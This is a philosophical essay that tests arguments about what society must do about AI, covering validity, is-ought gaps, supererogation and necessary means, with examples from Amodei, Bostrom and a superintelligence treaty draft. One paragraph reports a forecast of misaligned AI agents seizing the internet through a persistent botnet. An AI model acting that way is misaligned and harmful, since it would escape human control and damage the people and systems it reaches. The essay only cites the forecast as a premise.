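# Are arguments that society must pursue particular AI policies sound?

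## What the claims say and what would make them sound

Politicians, company heads and campaigners often tell society what it must do about artificial intelligence (AI). Some say humanity must build advanced AI soon. Others say governments must forbid its most powerful forms, developers must slow down, or one country must build advanced AI before its rival does. These are claims about obligation, and moral philosophers have long studied how to establish such claims. Testing an argument for one means writing down its premises, checking whether the conclusion follows from them, and then checking whether they are true. Disagreements about AI policy are often about a premise that nobody has written down.

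The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023, in an essay for his firm, a16z, that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children". In July 2026 the US congressman Brian Babin argued for racing in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), under a headline that America must do "whatever it takes" to win. Two pieces from September 2026 called for limits instead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace". The campaigner Andrea Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), wanted governments "to act now to prohibit superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive work.

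The four claims contradict one another less than their tone suggests. Andreessen writes about AI in general, in which he includes computer control systems and chatbots, while Miotti writes about superintelligence. A country could ban superintelligence and keep developing other AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took roughly this position in October 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence and in the same release praised the good that AI tools could do. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. The claims also differ on who must act ("we", America, the AI companies or governments), and nobody can test an argument that something must be done without knowing who is supposed to do what.

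### Valid arguments and sound ones

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are all true. For example, someone might argue that every technology that cures disease is safe, that AI cures disease, and that AI is therefore safe. This argument is valid, but its first premise is false (radiotherapy cures disease and can kill), so it is unsound. AI might still be safe, but this argument gives no reason to think so. Someone else might argue that some powerful technologies have turned out dangerous, that AI is a powerful technology, and that AI will therefore turn out dangerous. Both premises are true, but the argument is invalid because the conclusion could still be false.

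Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one premise, and it is fair to ask which. Two sound arguments cannot reach contradictory conclusions, so if one argument concludes that a government must permit superintelligence and another concludes that the same government must forbid it, at least one has a false premise or an invalid step.

Most arguments about AI involve probabilities, but they can still be valid. One premise has to state the probability ("there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster"), and another has to state what that probability requires ("nobody may run a one-in-ten chance of disaster"). A more common fault is using a word that changes meaning partway through the argument. For example, Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's prediction that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor. If that is true, and if society must give children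 such tutors when it can, then society must develop AI that can tutor children. It doesn't follow that society must develop superintelligence. An argument that uses "AI" to mean AI tutors in its premises and superintelligence in its conclusion is invalid, even if its premises are true.

### From "is" to "must"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually draw the lesson that purely factual premises never yield a moral conclusion by logic alone.

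Philosophers have proposed exceptions to the rule that no "ought" follows from facts alone. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that if tea-drinking is common in England, then it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought", but any other statement could replace the part about New Zealanders and the conclusion would still follow. John Searle made a more serious attempt in 1964. He argued from the fact that Jones uttered the words of a promise to the conclusion that Jones ought to do what he promised. Critics replied that this argument relies on a further moral premise, that people ought to keep their promises. Neither example shows how to derive an AI policy from a forecast alone.

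In his essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No conclusion about slowing down follows from this forecast alone. Such a conclusion also requires at least the premise that companies ought not to expose the public to such damage. Authors rarely state this premise because nearly everyone accepts it.

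Other arguments depend mostly on the unstated premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence delayed. It does state its moral premise: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a different standard in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people who already exist and considers what would lengthen their lives. On his simplest model, launching superintelligence at once is better than never launching it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. He claims only that this is optimal by his chosen standard and leaves other standards to later work. At a 10% risk of extinction, the treaty's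 standard rules out a launch that Bostrom's would favor over never launching, so more evidence about the risk would not settle the dispute. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy ranks the outcomes explicitly in a forum post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), writing that never developing superintelligence would be "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk".

An argument can use a goal in place of a moral premise, but then its "must" applies only to people who share that goal. Immanuel Kant called such instructions hypothetical imperatives. For example, the executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 states, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order*, 2025). The goal is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI (quoted in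 TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections*). For a French minister who doesn't share this goal, the order doesn't establish what France must do, and an American who does share it can still ask whether winning is worth what it would require. To turn the order's sentence into a moral requirement, one has to add and defend the claim that the United States *ought* to win.

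### The six parts of the argument

With the gaps filled in, most arguments for an AI "must" come out in the same shape:

1. **A factual premise or forecast.** Something is happening, or will or may happen.
2. **A value or goal.** Some outcome is one that the agent must secure, or must prevent.
3. **A necessity premise.** The agent cannot reach the goal, or cannot reach it acceptably, without the proposed policy.
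4. **An able agent.** Somebody in particular can carry the policy out.
5. **No weightier reason against it.**
6. **Therefore** that agent must carry it out.

Headlines tend to state the conclusion and leave readers to guess the rest of the argument. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closer to giving the whole argument. It includes a forecast (many experts put the chance of extinction around 10%), the value premise already quoted, a necessity premise (they think delay is "the only acceptable solution") and an agent (a coalition led by the United States and China). They also acknowledge downsides but judge that the danger outweighs them.

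The pattern is valid only if its second line is strong enough. If that line were only that some outcome would be good, the first five lines would show at most that the agent has most reason to act. That would support a recommendation, but not the "must" in the sixth line. The third line looks factual, but the word "acceptably" adds a value judgment. Scher and colleagues list several other ways to reduce the danger, including licensing and a joint international project, so when they call delay the only *acceptable* one, they are partly reporting evidence and partly setting a standard.

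Evidence can refute the forecast, and the necessity premise is false if another policy would achieve the same goal. The fourth line fails if nobody can carry out the policy. The treaty's drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist, though that may not amount to inability. The second and fifth lines can fail on moral grounds or because they rest on a wrong estimate of the policy's downsides.

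### Reasons that can lose

The fifth line marks the difference between two kinds of moral claim. A *pro tanto* reason counts in favor of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. An *all-things-considered* claim is about what someone should do after weighing every relevant reason. A doctor who has promised to be home for dinner has a pro tanto reason to leave the hospital at six. If a patient's heart stops at ten to six, all things considered she must stay. Her promise still has some force, since she owes her family a phone call. If the family had canceled dinner, she would owe them nothing, because her reason to leave would have disappeared rather than been outweighed.

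W. D. Ross gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Right and the Good* (1930), under the name "prima facie duty". He apologized for the phrase because it suggests something that only seems to be a duty. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto". In 1946, C. D. Broad wrote of "component" obligations that combine into a "resultant" one, much as forces do in mechanics.

Opposed pro tanto claims can both be true. Amodei accepts both that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" and that building it too fast "is reckless". But unless there are genuine moral dilemmas, one agent cannot have an all-things-considered requirement both to do something and to refrain from it. If the obligation in Andreessen's sentence is pro tanto, Miotti could accept the whole sentence and still demand a ban because the danger weighs more. If it is all-things-considered, Andreessen also needs the fifth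 line, and his sentence includes a version of it in the claim that AI is "far from a risk that we should fear". That claim is as important to his argument as the obligation is, and a list of benefits cannot establish it.

### A worked example

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, make a good specimen, because they number their premises and because little hangs on the outcome for anyone outside the profession. Shortened, with their numbering, the argument runs:

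- **P1.** With suitable AI tools, philosophers would be much better at finding literature, catching errors, framing questions and defending their claims.
- **P2.** If so, they would be significantly likelier to reach true views, or to get further toward them.
- **C1.** So they would be significantly likelier to do that.
- **P3.** If philosophers come to hold more true views over a period, or get further toward them, philosophy progresses.
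- **C2.** So philosophy would probably progress significantly more with the tools than without.
- **P4.** Within a decade AI will probably be good enough to provide them.
- **P5.** Unless philosophers help to develop the tools, they will probably be significantly less useful.
- **P6.** Philosophers should work to increase philosophical progress, by any given method, in proportion to how much it lets them increase it, at least insofar as they should be philosophizing at all.
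- **C3.** So philosophers should put significant effort into developing and theorizing about such AI now, and should use it once it exists.

P1 to P5 are all descriptions or forecasts, so without P6 the argument would only show what would help philosophy. P6 introduces the "should", and Clay and Ontiveros know that it needs support. They first argue that philosophical progress is valuable, chiefly because truer philosophy contributes to other research, journalism and policy. Then they need a principle that leads from value to obligation. "Maximize value" would suffice, but they decline to defend anything so demanding. They instead propose that people should try to increase value where the net gain would be great, with effort that matches the gain.

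That principle introduces the word "obligated", and a reader can accept every claim about the usefulness of AI and still doubt the principle, because many acts would do great good and yet seem optional. Clay and Ontiveros partly anticipate this objection in a footnote about scalar consequentialists, who rank acts as better or worse by their results and deny that there are obligations. They suggest that scalar consequentialists could restate the argument using degrees of rightness. They could, but the conclusion would then be a recommendation rather than an obligation.

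The conclusion is also only pro tanto, meaning that other duties can outweigh it. A philosopher who ought to be driving a partner to the hospital has no duty to advance philosophy that afternoon. Clay and Ontiveros place the duty on philosophers as a community and hold that it lapses once enough of them act on it. Similarly, the need for work in ethics does not oblige every philosopher to become an ethicist. Claims about what society must do often have this structure too, and they leave open what any particular member must do.

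Of the factual premises, P4 was a forecast when Clay and Ontiveros were writing in 2023, and it needs little defense now. P5 is easier to dispute. It is a weakened necessity premise, on which the tools would be possible without philosophers' help, but worse. Clay and Ontiveros support it by listing work that they think needs philosophers: judging the tools' output, designing how the tools fit into the profession's journals and databases, and working out when their results deserve trust. If general-purpose AI served philosophers nearly as well without this work, the effort required of them would shrink accordingly. A smaller gap is that C3 contains the word "now", but neither P4 nor P5 shows that work done later would achieve less.

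### Whether a moral premise can be true

A sound argument needs true premises, and some philosophers doubt that moral premises can be true.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, which do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them, and that some moral claims get them right. David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defends this view. For a realist, a moral argument is sound in the same sense as an argument in geology. If one person thinks a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and another thinks it is acceptable given the potential benefits, at least one of them is mistaken. But it is hard to find out which, because no instrument detects moral facts. A realist may therefore have to admit that an argument is either sound or not, and that nobody can yet tell.

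Expressivists hold that moral claims voice attitudes, such as disapproval or a plan about how to live, instead of describing facts. Peter Geach objected in the 1960s that this seems to make ordinary moral arguments invalid. An example is "If risking strangers' lives is wrong, then launching is wrong; risking strangers' lives is wrong; so launching is wrong." Someone who asserts the first premise isn't disapproving of anything, so "wrong" seems to mean something different there than in the second premise, and the conclusion seems not to follow. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have answered that a person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has attitudes that clash, like someone who plans to spend noon in both Paris and London. On their view, to call it true that cruelty is wrong is just to reaffirm that cruelty is wrong. Philosophers still dispute whether these answers fully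 work. If they do, an expressivist who calls a moral argument sound is agreeing that the conclusion follows and endorsing the premises.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but deny that there are any such facts. J. L. Mackie argued for this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). On his view, "societies must not risk extinction" is false in much the way that "witches cause storms" is false. If he is right, no argument that rests on a moral requirement is sound, whichever policy it supports. This doesn't favor developers, since error theorists reject "developers have a right to build" along with "developers must stop". At least in Mackie's version, error theory still allows hypothetical uses of "must", such as claims about what people must do if they want to survive.

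Realists and expressivists can argue about most of AI policy in the same way. Both treat forecasts, the effects of a policy and the powers of governments as factual matters. Both can also test moral premises by comparing cases. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", such as those of nuclear power, where societies guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a heart patient who weighs a risky operation against a disease that will otherwise be fatal. A realist takes such comparisons as evidence about what is right, and an expressivist takes them as pressure to make one's attitudes consistent. Both will ask anyone who accepts the nuclear standard but waives it for AI to name a relevant difference. Both will also ask whether it is enough that humanity, like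 Bostrom's patient, is already dying. Their approaches differ only if two people have removed every inconsistency from their views and still disagree, for example about whether lives that may never begin should count. The realist will then insist that one of them has the facts wrong, while the expressivist can also call one of them wrong but takes a side in the moral dispute by doing so.

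## How a requirement differs from a recommendation

People often argue that some AI policy would be best and then conclude that society must adopt it. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how a requirement differs from a recommendation. Someone who breaks a requirement acts wrongly unless they have an excuse. Declining a recommendation means passing up what there was most reason to do, or what would have been better, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

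### "Must" and "ought"

English marks the difference in its verbs. In a 2008 example from the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, which Vander Klok and Hohaus repeat, employees *must* wash their hands, and non-employees really *ought* to wash theirs too. Employees who don't wash their hands break a rule, whereas customers who don't are only ignoring good advice.

Silk gives more evidence in *What Normative Terms Mean and Why It Matters for Ethical Theory*. It makes sense to say "I should help the poor, but I don't have to", but not "I must help the poor, but it isn't as if I should". A speaker can also follow "ought" with the stronger "must" ("I ought to help; in fact, I must"), but not the reverse. "Some" and "all" behave similarly, since it is odd to say "All the children came to the party; in fact, some of them did".

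A speaker who says "must" rules out every alternative. McNamara's *Must I Do What I Ought?* describes two colleagues who usually drive to work by one of two highway exits. The passenger knows a bridge beyond the second exit has closed, but at the first exit says only, "You ought to turn here." The driver carries on to the second exit and is later annoyed. The advice was true but misleading, because "ought" suggested that the other exit would also do. Hohaus, Weingartz and Boomars (2024) make the same point about trains. If only the A-line runs to Harlem, someone who wants to go there by train *must* take it, and "should" sounds wrong.

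McNamara explains the contrast by dividing a person's options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and then ranking the acceptable ones from worst to best:

- One *must* do whatever one does in every acceptable option.
- One *ought* to do whatever one does in the best of the acceptable options.
- One *can* do whatever one does in at least one acceptable option.

(There may be no best option, because each has a better one above it. Under McNamara's exact definition, one therefore ought to do something when some acceptable option includes doing it and so does every acceptable option ranked at least as high.) It follows that one ought to do whatever one must do, and can do whatever one ought to do, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. If the bridge is open but slow, the driver ought to take the first exit but can still take the second.

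Von Fintel and Iatridou explain the difference with two sets of standards instead of one ranking. Something must happen if it happens in every option that best meets the first set, such as a health code. It ought to happen if it happens in every one of those options that also best meets the second set, such as good manners. *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?*, by Broome, illustrates a similar account with an examiner who must grade every exam and ought also to add useful comments.

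Silk thinks "should" describes what one would have to do if certain conditions held, without implying that they do hold. Suppose someone has promised to help Alice move. The promise binds only if nothing more urgent comes up, such as a drowning child on the way to her apartment. Someone who says "I should help Alice" leaves open whether something more urgent has come up, while someone who says "I must help Alice" implies that it hasn't.

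*‘Must’, ‘Ought’ and the Structure of Standards*, by Björnsson and Shanklin, gives counterexamples to both of these accounts. Against Silk, they describe two people choosing between Highway 9 and Route 17 who agree on every fact and on how much each consideration matters. Route 17 is slightly better, all things considered. Nothing is left open, so on Silk's account "we must take Route 17" should sound fine, but it is too strong, and "we ought to" is right. Against von Fintel and Iatridou, they describe a department that can't hold a seminar on Monday because the speaker is away, or on Tuesday because of a promise to keep that day free. Two separate considerations leave only Wednesday, yet the natural conclusion is "we have to", not "we ought to". Björnsson and Shanklin propose that "must" goes with a pass-or-fail standard and "ought" with a scale from worse to better. McNamara's account includes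 both, since he first separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones and then ranks the acceptable ones. Linguists have not settled on one account, but on all of these it can be true that someone ought to do something but doesn't have to.

The words are still an unreliable guide to what a speaker is claiming. As Björnsson and Shanklin point out, a friend who says that you *must* see the new Rembrandt exhibition is recommending it strongly and won't hold you to account if you don't go. A campaigner who says "must" may also be making a strong recommendation. Silk adds that speakers who say "must" nearly always endorse the standard they are invoking, while speakers can use "have to" and "be required to" simply to report a standard. For example, a lawyer can say that a company is required to file a safety report even if she thinks the law is foolish.

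Broome doubts that philosophers should change their thinking much because of this research. He imagines a cheese-tasting at which a friend tells you that you ought to try a cheese because you would love it, and ought not to because of your health. You already knew both things and wanted to know whether, given both, you ought to try it. Broome wants philosophers to keep "ought" for this final question and to say "morality requires" or "the law requires" when they mean one standard among several. He also thinks the usual linguistic theory has a false implication. Suppose you ought to visit your mother-in-law, and ought not to visit her without telling her you are coming. The theory implies that you ought to tell her you are coming. Broome replies that this can't be true if you aren't going to go.

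Broome's doubts don't remove the distinction between requirements and recommendations. He observes that diners have reason to order the food they like but no duty to, and he calls "obligation" a moral or legal word that philosophers shouldn't use as the noun for "ought". Silk agrees that facts about language can't show whether any good act is optional. They show that the idea is coherent, but whether such acts exist is a question for ethics.

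### Required, forbidden and optional acts

Moral philosophers once classed every act as required, forbidden, or morally indifferent. J. O. Urmson objected in "Saints and Heroes" (1958) that this leaves no room for some of the best things people do. He described soldiers practicing with live grenades when one man drops his, and another throws himself on it and dies to save the rest. His act was neither forbidden nor indifferent. But if it was a duty, every other soldier close enough to do the same failed in his duty by staying where he was. Urmson thought nobody could say that of them, and no officer could have ordered the act.

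Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*, meaning better than some permissible alternative but not required. The Latin root means paying out more than one owes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the word to the Latin version of the parable of the Good Samaritan. Catholic theologians distinguished commandments, which bind everyone, from counsels, such as giving all one's goods to the poor, which are for those who seek perfection. Luther and Calvin answered that no one can do everything God requires, let alone more. Many people who perform heroic acts say they had to do them, but they would probably deny that everyone else in their position would have had to do the same.

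Supererogatory acts can also be small. In McNamara, in *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE*, someone has a duty to be the first to tell another person some slightly delicate news, and may do it by email, by phone or in person. The more personal ways are morally better. The options then look like this:

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Required | Being the one who breaks the news |
| Best, but not required | Breaking it in person |
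| Indifferent | Carrying a pen at the time |
| Permissible, but less than best | Phoning or emailing |
| Forbidden | Letting the other person hear it first from someone else |

Emailing is the least one may permissibly do. A phone call is more than one has to do but less than one ought to do, and this is not a contradiction. So when someone makes a moral claim about a policy, we need to determine both which options are permissible and which is best.

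### The paradox of supererogation

It is not obvious how an act can be best and also optional. Joseph Raz stated the difficulty in a passage that Silk quotes, and in outline it runs:

1. If a supererogatory act deserves praise, there are reasons for it, and they outweigh the reasons against it.
2. One ought, all things considered, to do what the weightier reasons support.
3. Someone who fails to do what they ought to do, all things considered, acts wrongly and deserves blame.
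4. So someone who omits a supererogatory act acts wrongly, and the act was not optional after all.

An argument that moves from "this AI policy is best" to "society must adopt it" takes the same steps. Silk suspects that "ought" changes meaning partway through. If it means only "would do best to", the second line is plausible but the third is not, because people do not always deserve blame for choosing less than the best. If it means "must", the third line is plausible, but the second assumes what a believer in supererogation denies. This shows where the argument can go wrong, but not why weightier reasons would ever fail to require an act. Philosophers have offered several explanations.

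One explanation of the difference is that reasons play two roles. Joshua Gert distinguishes a reason's *requiring* strength, which exposes people to criticism if they act against it, from its *justifying* strength, which answers such criticism. Some reasons have only justifying strength. Patricia Greenspan draws a similar line between reasons that count against an act, which can require people to do something else, and reasons that count only in favor of an act, which make it worth choosing without requiring anyone to choose it.

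Knoks and Streit, in *Beyond reasons and obligations*, turn this idea into a formal logic and test it on a rescue. Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. You can save either one at no cost to yourself, or save both and lose your legs. Knoks and Streit treat Alice's danger and Bob's danger as requiring reasons, and the loss of your legs as a reason that only justifies. To find what you *ought* to do, they look at the requiring reasons alone, and the answer is to save both. To find what you *must* do, they let the justifying reason in as well. You can't save Alice, save Bob and keep your legs, but you can have any two of the three:

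- save Alice and Bob, and lose your legs;
- save Alice and keep your legs;
- save Bob and keep your legs.

You save at least one person in every case, so that much is required. Saving both is still permissible and best, but the loss of your legs would justify not doing so. If you could save both without any loss to yourself, you would have no such justification and would have to save both. The logic matches the verdicts most people reach, but only because Knoks and Streit classify the loss of your legs as "justifying only" to begin with. Someone who doubts that classification will want to know what supports it.

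One obvious explanation for why some good acts are optional is that they demand too much sacrifice. John Rawls held that supererogatory acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". On this view, there is a limit to how much any one person can be required to sacrifice. The limit presumably varies with the need. One must ruin a good suit to pull a child from a pond, but need not give up one's legs to save a second person. Raz gives a related explanation. He thinks people sometimes have a permission to set the balance of reasons aside, which protects their freedom to pursue their own goals. Jonathan Dancy objected that this assumes what Raz needed to establish, that personal goals have a standing of their own, independent of what one ought to do. Sacrifice also can't explain every case, since forgiving an old slight or doing a small favor may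 require almost none and still seem optional.

Even when an act is optional because of the sacrifice it involves, there can be a requirement about how to do it. In Joe Horton's example, a building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, but you will lose your arms if you save either or both. Doing nothing therefore seems permissible, but saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice.

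John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) suggests another way out of the paradox. Mill observed that people don't call an act wrong unless they think the person who did it ought to suffer some penalty, if only a bad conscience. In a related view, Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) holds that a moral obligation is something other people have the authority to demand, and that an act is wrong if others could rightly blame someone for doing it without an excuse. The best reasons can then favor an act that no one may demand. The soldier's comrades had strong reason to want him to fall on the grenade, but they had no authority to demand it.

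Mill and Darwall explain obligation in terms of blame, but the blame has to be deserved and not merely useful. Blaming an innocent person might deter others, but it wouldn't make what the person did wrong. Critics also object that people deserve blame because they acted wrongly, so blame can't be what makes the act wrong. If the critics are right, Mill and Darwall haven't explained obligation, though deserved blame could still be good evidence of an obligation without being what creates it.

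### The case against supererogation

Some philosophers accept the paradox's conclusion. In *Must We Be Perfect?* (2023), Fritts and Miller argue that we are always obligated to do the best available act, or one of the best if several tie. They call this view *perfectionism*. It doesn't specify what makes an act best, and it doesn't by itself commit them to maximizing expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.

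Fritts and Miller first argue that the main moral theories have no natural place for supererogation, or doing more good than duty requires. On a common reading of Kant, an act has moral worth only if one does it from duty, so an act beyond duty would have none. Standard utilitarianism requires whatever produces the best results, so no one can do better than it requires. A virtue ethicist might say that an act is right if it comes close enough to what a perfectly virtuous person would do, but Fritts and Miller ask why "close enough" should be the target when a more virtuous act is available. They concede that their survey isn't conclusive and that philosophers have built versions of each theory with room for supererogation. But they object that these versions make room for it because people want it there.

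Fritts and Miller think people want duty to stop short of the best because of intuitions that have other explanations. We don't always blame people who fall short of the best, but that may be because they have excuses, which for Fritts and Miller include ignorance, inability and the extreme difficulty of what morality asked. We also have a motive to believe that morality demands little. Psychologists have found that people overrate their own morality and often behave worse after doing something good. Finally, if duty stops short of the best, someone should be able to say where it stops and why. Perfectionists avoid that problem because they hold that duty requires the best.

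The appeal to excuses works better for hard cases than for easy ones. Someone who doesn't do a neighbor a small favor isn't ignorant, incapable or overburdened, so a perfectionist has to call this a minor wrong. Many people will find that harder to believe than that some kindness is optional. In the case of the soldier who stays where he is, both sides agree that nobody should blame him and disagree only about whether he did an excusable wrong or no wrong at all. The difference matters because someone who has done an excusable wrong may owe an apology or some effort to make up for it, and it would be strange for the survivors to apologize for not being the one who died.

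The psychological findings give good reason to think that people underestimate their duties. But the findings are compatible with duty requiring more than most people think and still less than the best possible act. Nobody can say exactly where duty ends, but there can be clear cases on either side without an exact boundary. A soldier who sees the grenade fall, for example, must at least shout a warning. The case against supererogation therefore seems weaker than the case for it, though the question remains open. If Fritts and Miller are right, then whoever shows that an AI policy is best has also shown that those who can adopt it must. Advocates can argue that way, but they then need perfectionism as a premise, and it is at least as controversial as most forecasts about AI.

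### A test for policy claims

When someone claims that an agent must adopt an AI policy, the policy is a requirement if declining without an excuse would be wrong, so that others could rightly blame the agent. If declining would only be worse than adopting the policy, it is a recommendation, however strong.

Blame is evidence that a policy was required only if it is blame for declining to adopt the policy. McNamara doubts that judgments of people always match judgments of their acts. For example, an official might fund a laboratory that the government was required to fund, but only because the official's brother runs it. The official deserves blame even though the funding was required. Anger after a disaster is also poor evidence, since the public may blame an official for failing to prevent something that nobody could have foreseen.

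Suppose a campaigner says that society must fund more AI safety research, meaning work on testing AI systems and keeping them from causing harm. Whether this is a requirement or a recommendation depends on who is supposed to pay. A philanthropist with $10 million to give away might spend it on malaria nets instead. Even if the research would have done more good, it is hard to see whom she has wronged or who could have demanded the money, so for her the claim looks like a recommendation. Fritts and Miller would disagree and say that she had to make the better gift. If she does choose to fund research, Horton's case suggests that when two projects cost the same and one would plainly achieve everything the other would and more, she should not pick the lesser one.

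Rawls's exemption protects people from having to sacrifice themselves, but a government spends other people's money, so the cost falls on taxpayers and on whatever else the budget would have bought. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that governments can act beyond duty at all, partly because how they raise and spend money is usually a matter of justice. Even if they can't, it doesn't follow that they must always choose the best use of each dollar. A minister who funds hospital beds instead of another safety laboratory can point out that patients have a claim on the same money, and this may be an adequate justification even if the laboratory would have done somewhat more good.

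It would be harder to defend a government that let hospitals rely on AI systems to choose drug doses and paid nobody to find out whether the systems were safe. Patients could rightly complain that the government had let others put them at risk without taking basic care. So this government may be required to fund a minimum of safety research, just as there was a minimum standard for delivering the delicate news, and funding beyond that may be only recommended. The campaigner's call for "more" doesn't distinguish between the two. To show that the government *must* spend more, the campaigner has to argue that current spending falls short of what the government owes the people at risk, not just that another grant would do a great deal of good.

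## When a policy is required as the only means to an end

Few people want an AI policy for its own sake. They want cures, safety or victory, and they argue that society must adopt the policy because nothing else will achieve the goal. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright studied arguments of this form in 1963 under the name *practical inference*. His standard example is about a cold hut:

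1. A wants to make the hut habitable.
2. Unless A heats the hut, it will not become habitable.
3. Therefore A must heat the hut.

The first premise states what A wants, and the second states a fact about temperature and human bodies. Neither is a moral claim, and the "must" in the conclusion isn't moral either. It no longer applies if A gives up the goal, and von Wright noted that people sometimes do this when they see what the goal would require and can't bring themselves to do it. He later used the same pattern to explain actions, in *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972). In that version, the conclusion is roughly that A sets about heating the hut, and the premises help an onlooker understand why A is chopping wood.

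The argument is valid if its conclusion means only that A must heat the hut or else go without what A wants. It is invalid if the conclusion means that A must heat the hut all things considered, because A may have a stronger reason to leave it cold. For example, the only firewood might belong to a neighbor who needs it. Advocates of a policy often show that it is necessary in the first sense and then treat it as necessary all things considered.

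The word "habitable" also needs a definition. A family with a baby needs a warm hut, but a climber with a good sleeping bag may happily spend a night in one at freezing point. A stricter standard can be met in fewer ways, so an advocate can make a policy look necessary just by raising the standard.

### Necessary and sufficient means

A means is *necessary* if the end won't come about without it, and *sufficient* if it will bring the end about. Lighting a wood stove would be sufficient to warm a hut, but an electric heater would be too, so neither is necessary. Only some form of heating is necessary, and even that may not be sufficient to make the hut habitable, since the roof may leak. Many means are neither necessary nor sufficient and only make the end more likely.

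In *Instrumental Reasoning Reconsidered*, Spielthenner points out that reasoning about means can lead to different normative conclusions, depending on its structure. If a means is necessary, the argument can support the conclusion that an agent must use it. If several means would each be sufficient, the argument shows only that the agent could use any of them, or ought to use the cheapest or safest.

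In the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, civil servants mock politicians for ignoring this difference. They call the mistake politicians' logic: something must be done; this is something; therefore we must do it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a requirement to do A or B or C isn't a requirement to do A. If a pan of oil catches fire, the cook must take at least one adequate option, such as covering the pan or using a fire blanket. It doesn't follow that the cook must use the blanket, and still less that the cook must throw water on the oil, which is also "something" but would spread the fire.

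The argument becomes valid if someone adds that A is the only adequate option. To defend that premise, they have to show what is wrong with each alternative. Broad descriptions of what must be done are easier to defend than narrow ones. "Heat the hut" is more clearly necessary than "light the stove by six o'clock", but it gives less guidance. Someone who has shown that a government must do something broad, such as making AI safer, still has to argue separately for each detail of a bill.

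### When a duty passes to the means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant separated hypothetical imperatives, such as von Wright's "must", from moral ones. He remarked that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good if each works. A *categorical* imperative binds people regardless of what they want. The instruction to use arsenic no longer applies to the poisoner if he decides not to kill anyone, but the prohibition on murder still applies to him if he stops caring about morality.

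Philippa Foot doubted that this contrast gives morality any special authority. Rules of etiquette, she argued in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who thinks the custom silly is still supposed to answer a formal invitation in the third person, but may have no reason to do so. Foot suggested that moral rules likewise give reasons only to people who care about things like justice or other people's suffering. She later abandoned this view. Even if it is correct, arguments about AI catastrophe would lose little force, because nearly everyone cares about surviving, while arguments from ends that fewer people share, such as American dominance, would lose more.

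When someone has a duty to reach an end, they normally also have a duty to take the only means of reaching it. For example, a parent who must get a sick child to a hospital, and who has a car but no phone, must drive. If reaching the end would merely be good, taking the means is recommended rather than required. And if the duty to reach the end is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, so is the duty to take the means.

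Sometimes a duty to achieve an end creates no duty to take the only means to it. A surgeon has a duty to save five patients who need organs, but if the only way to save them is to kill a healthy visitor, the surgeon must let them die. An argument that a policy is required because it is the only means to an end therefore has to show that the policy is permissible, or that the end is important enough to make it so.

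A duty to pursue an end may also fail to pass to a necessary means when nobody will supply the other things the end requires. If the hut needs both heat and a new roof, and nobody will mend the roof, then burning the wood is a waste. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a harder example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which would be worse than declining so that somebody else could. Accepting is necessary for the best outcome, but Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline. Others reply that he can't use his own future laziness as an excuse. A slowdown in AI raises the same difficulty, because most of its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

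### From an option to a "must"

In the second half of 2026, leading figures in the AI industry moved from asking for the ability to slow AI down to insisting on a slowdown. In June, a cofounder of Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. That is a claim about what would be good, and it would not have been wrong simply to disagree.

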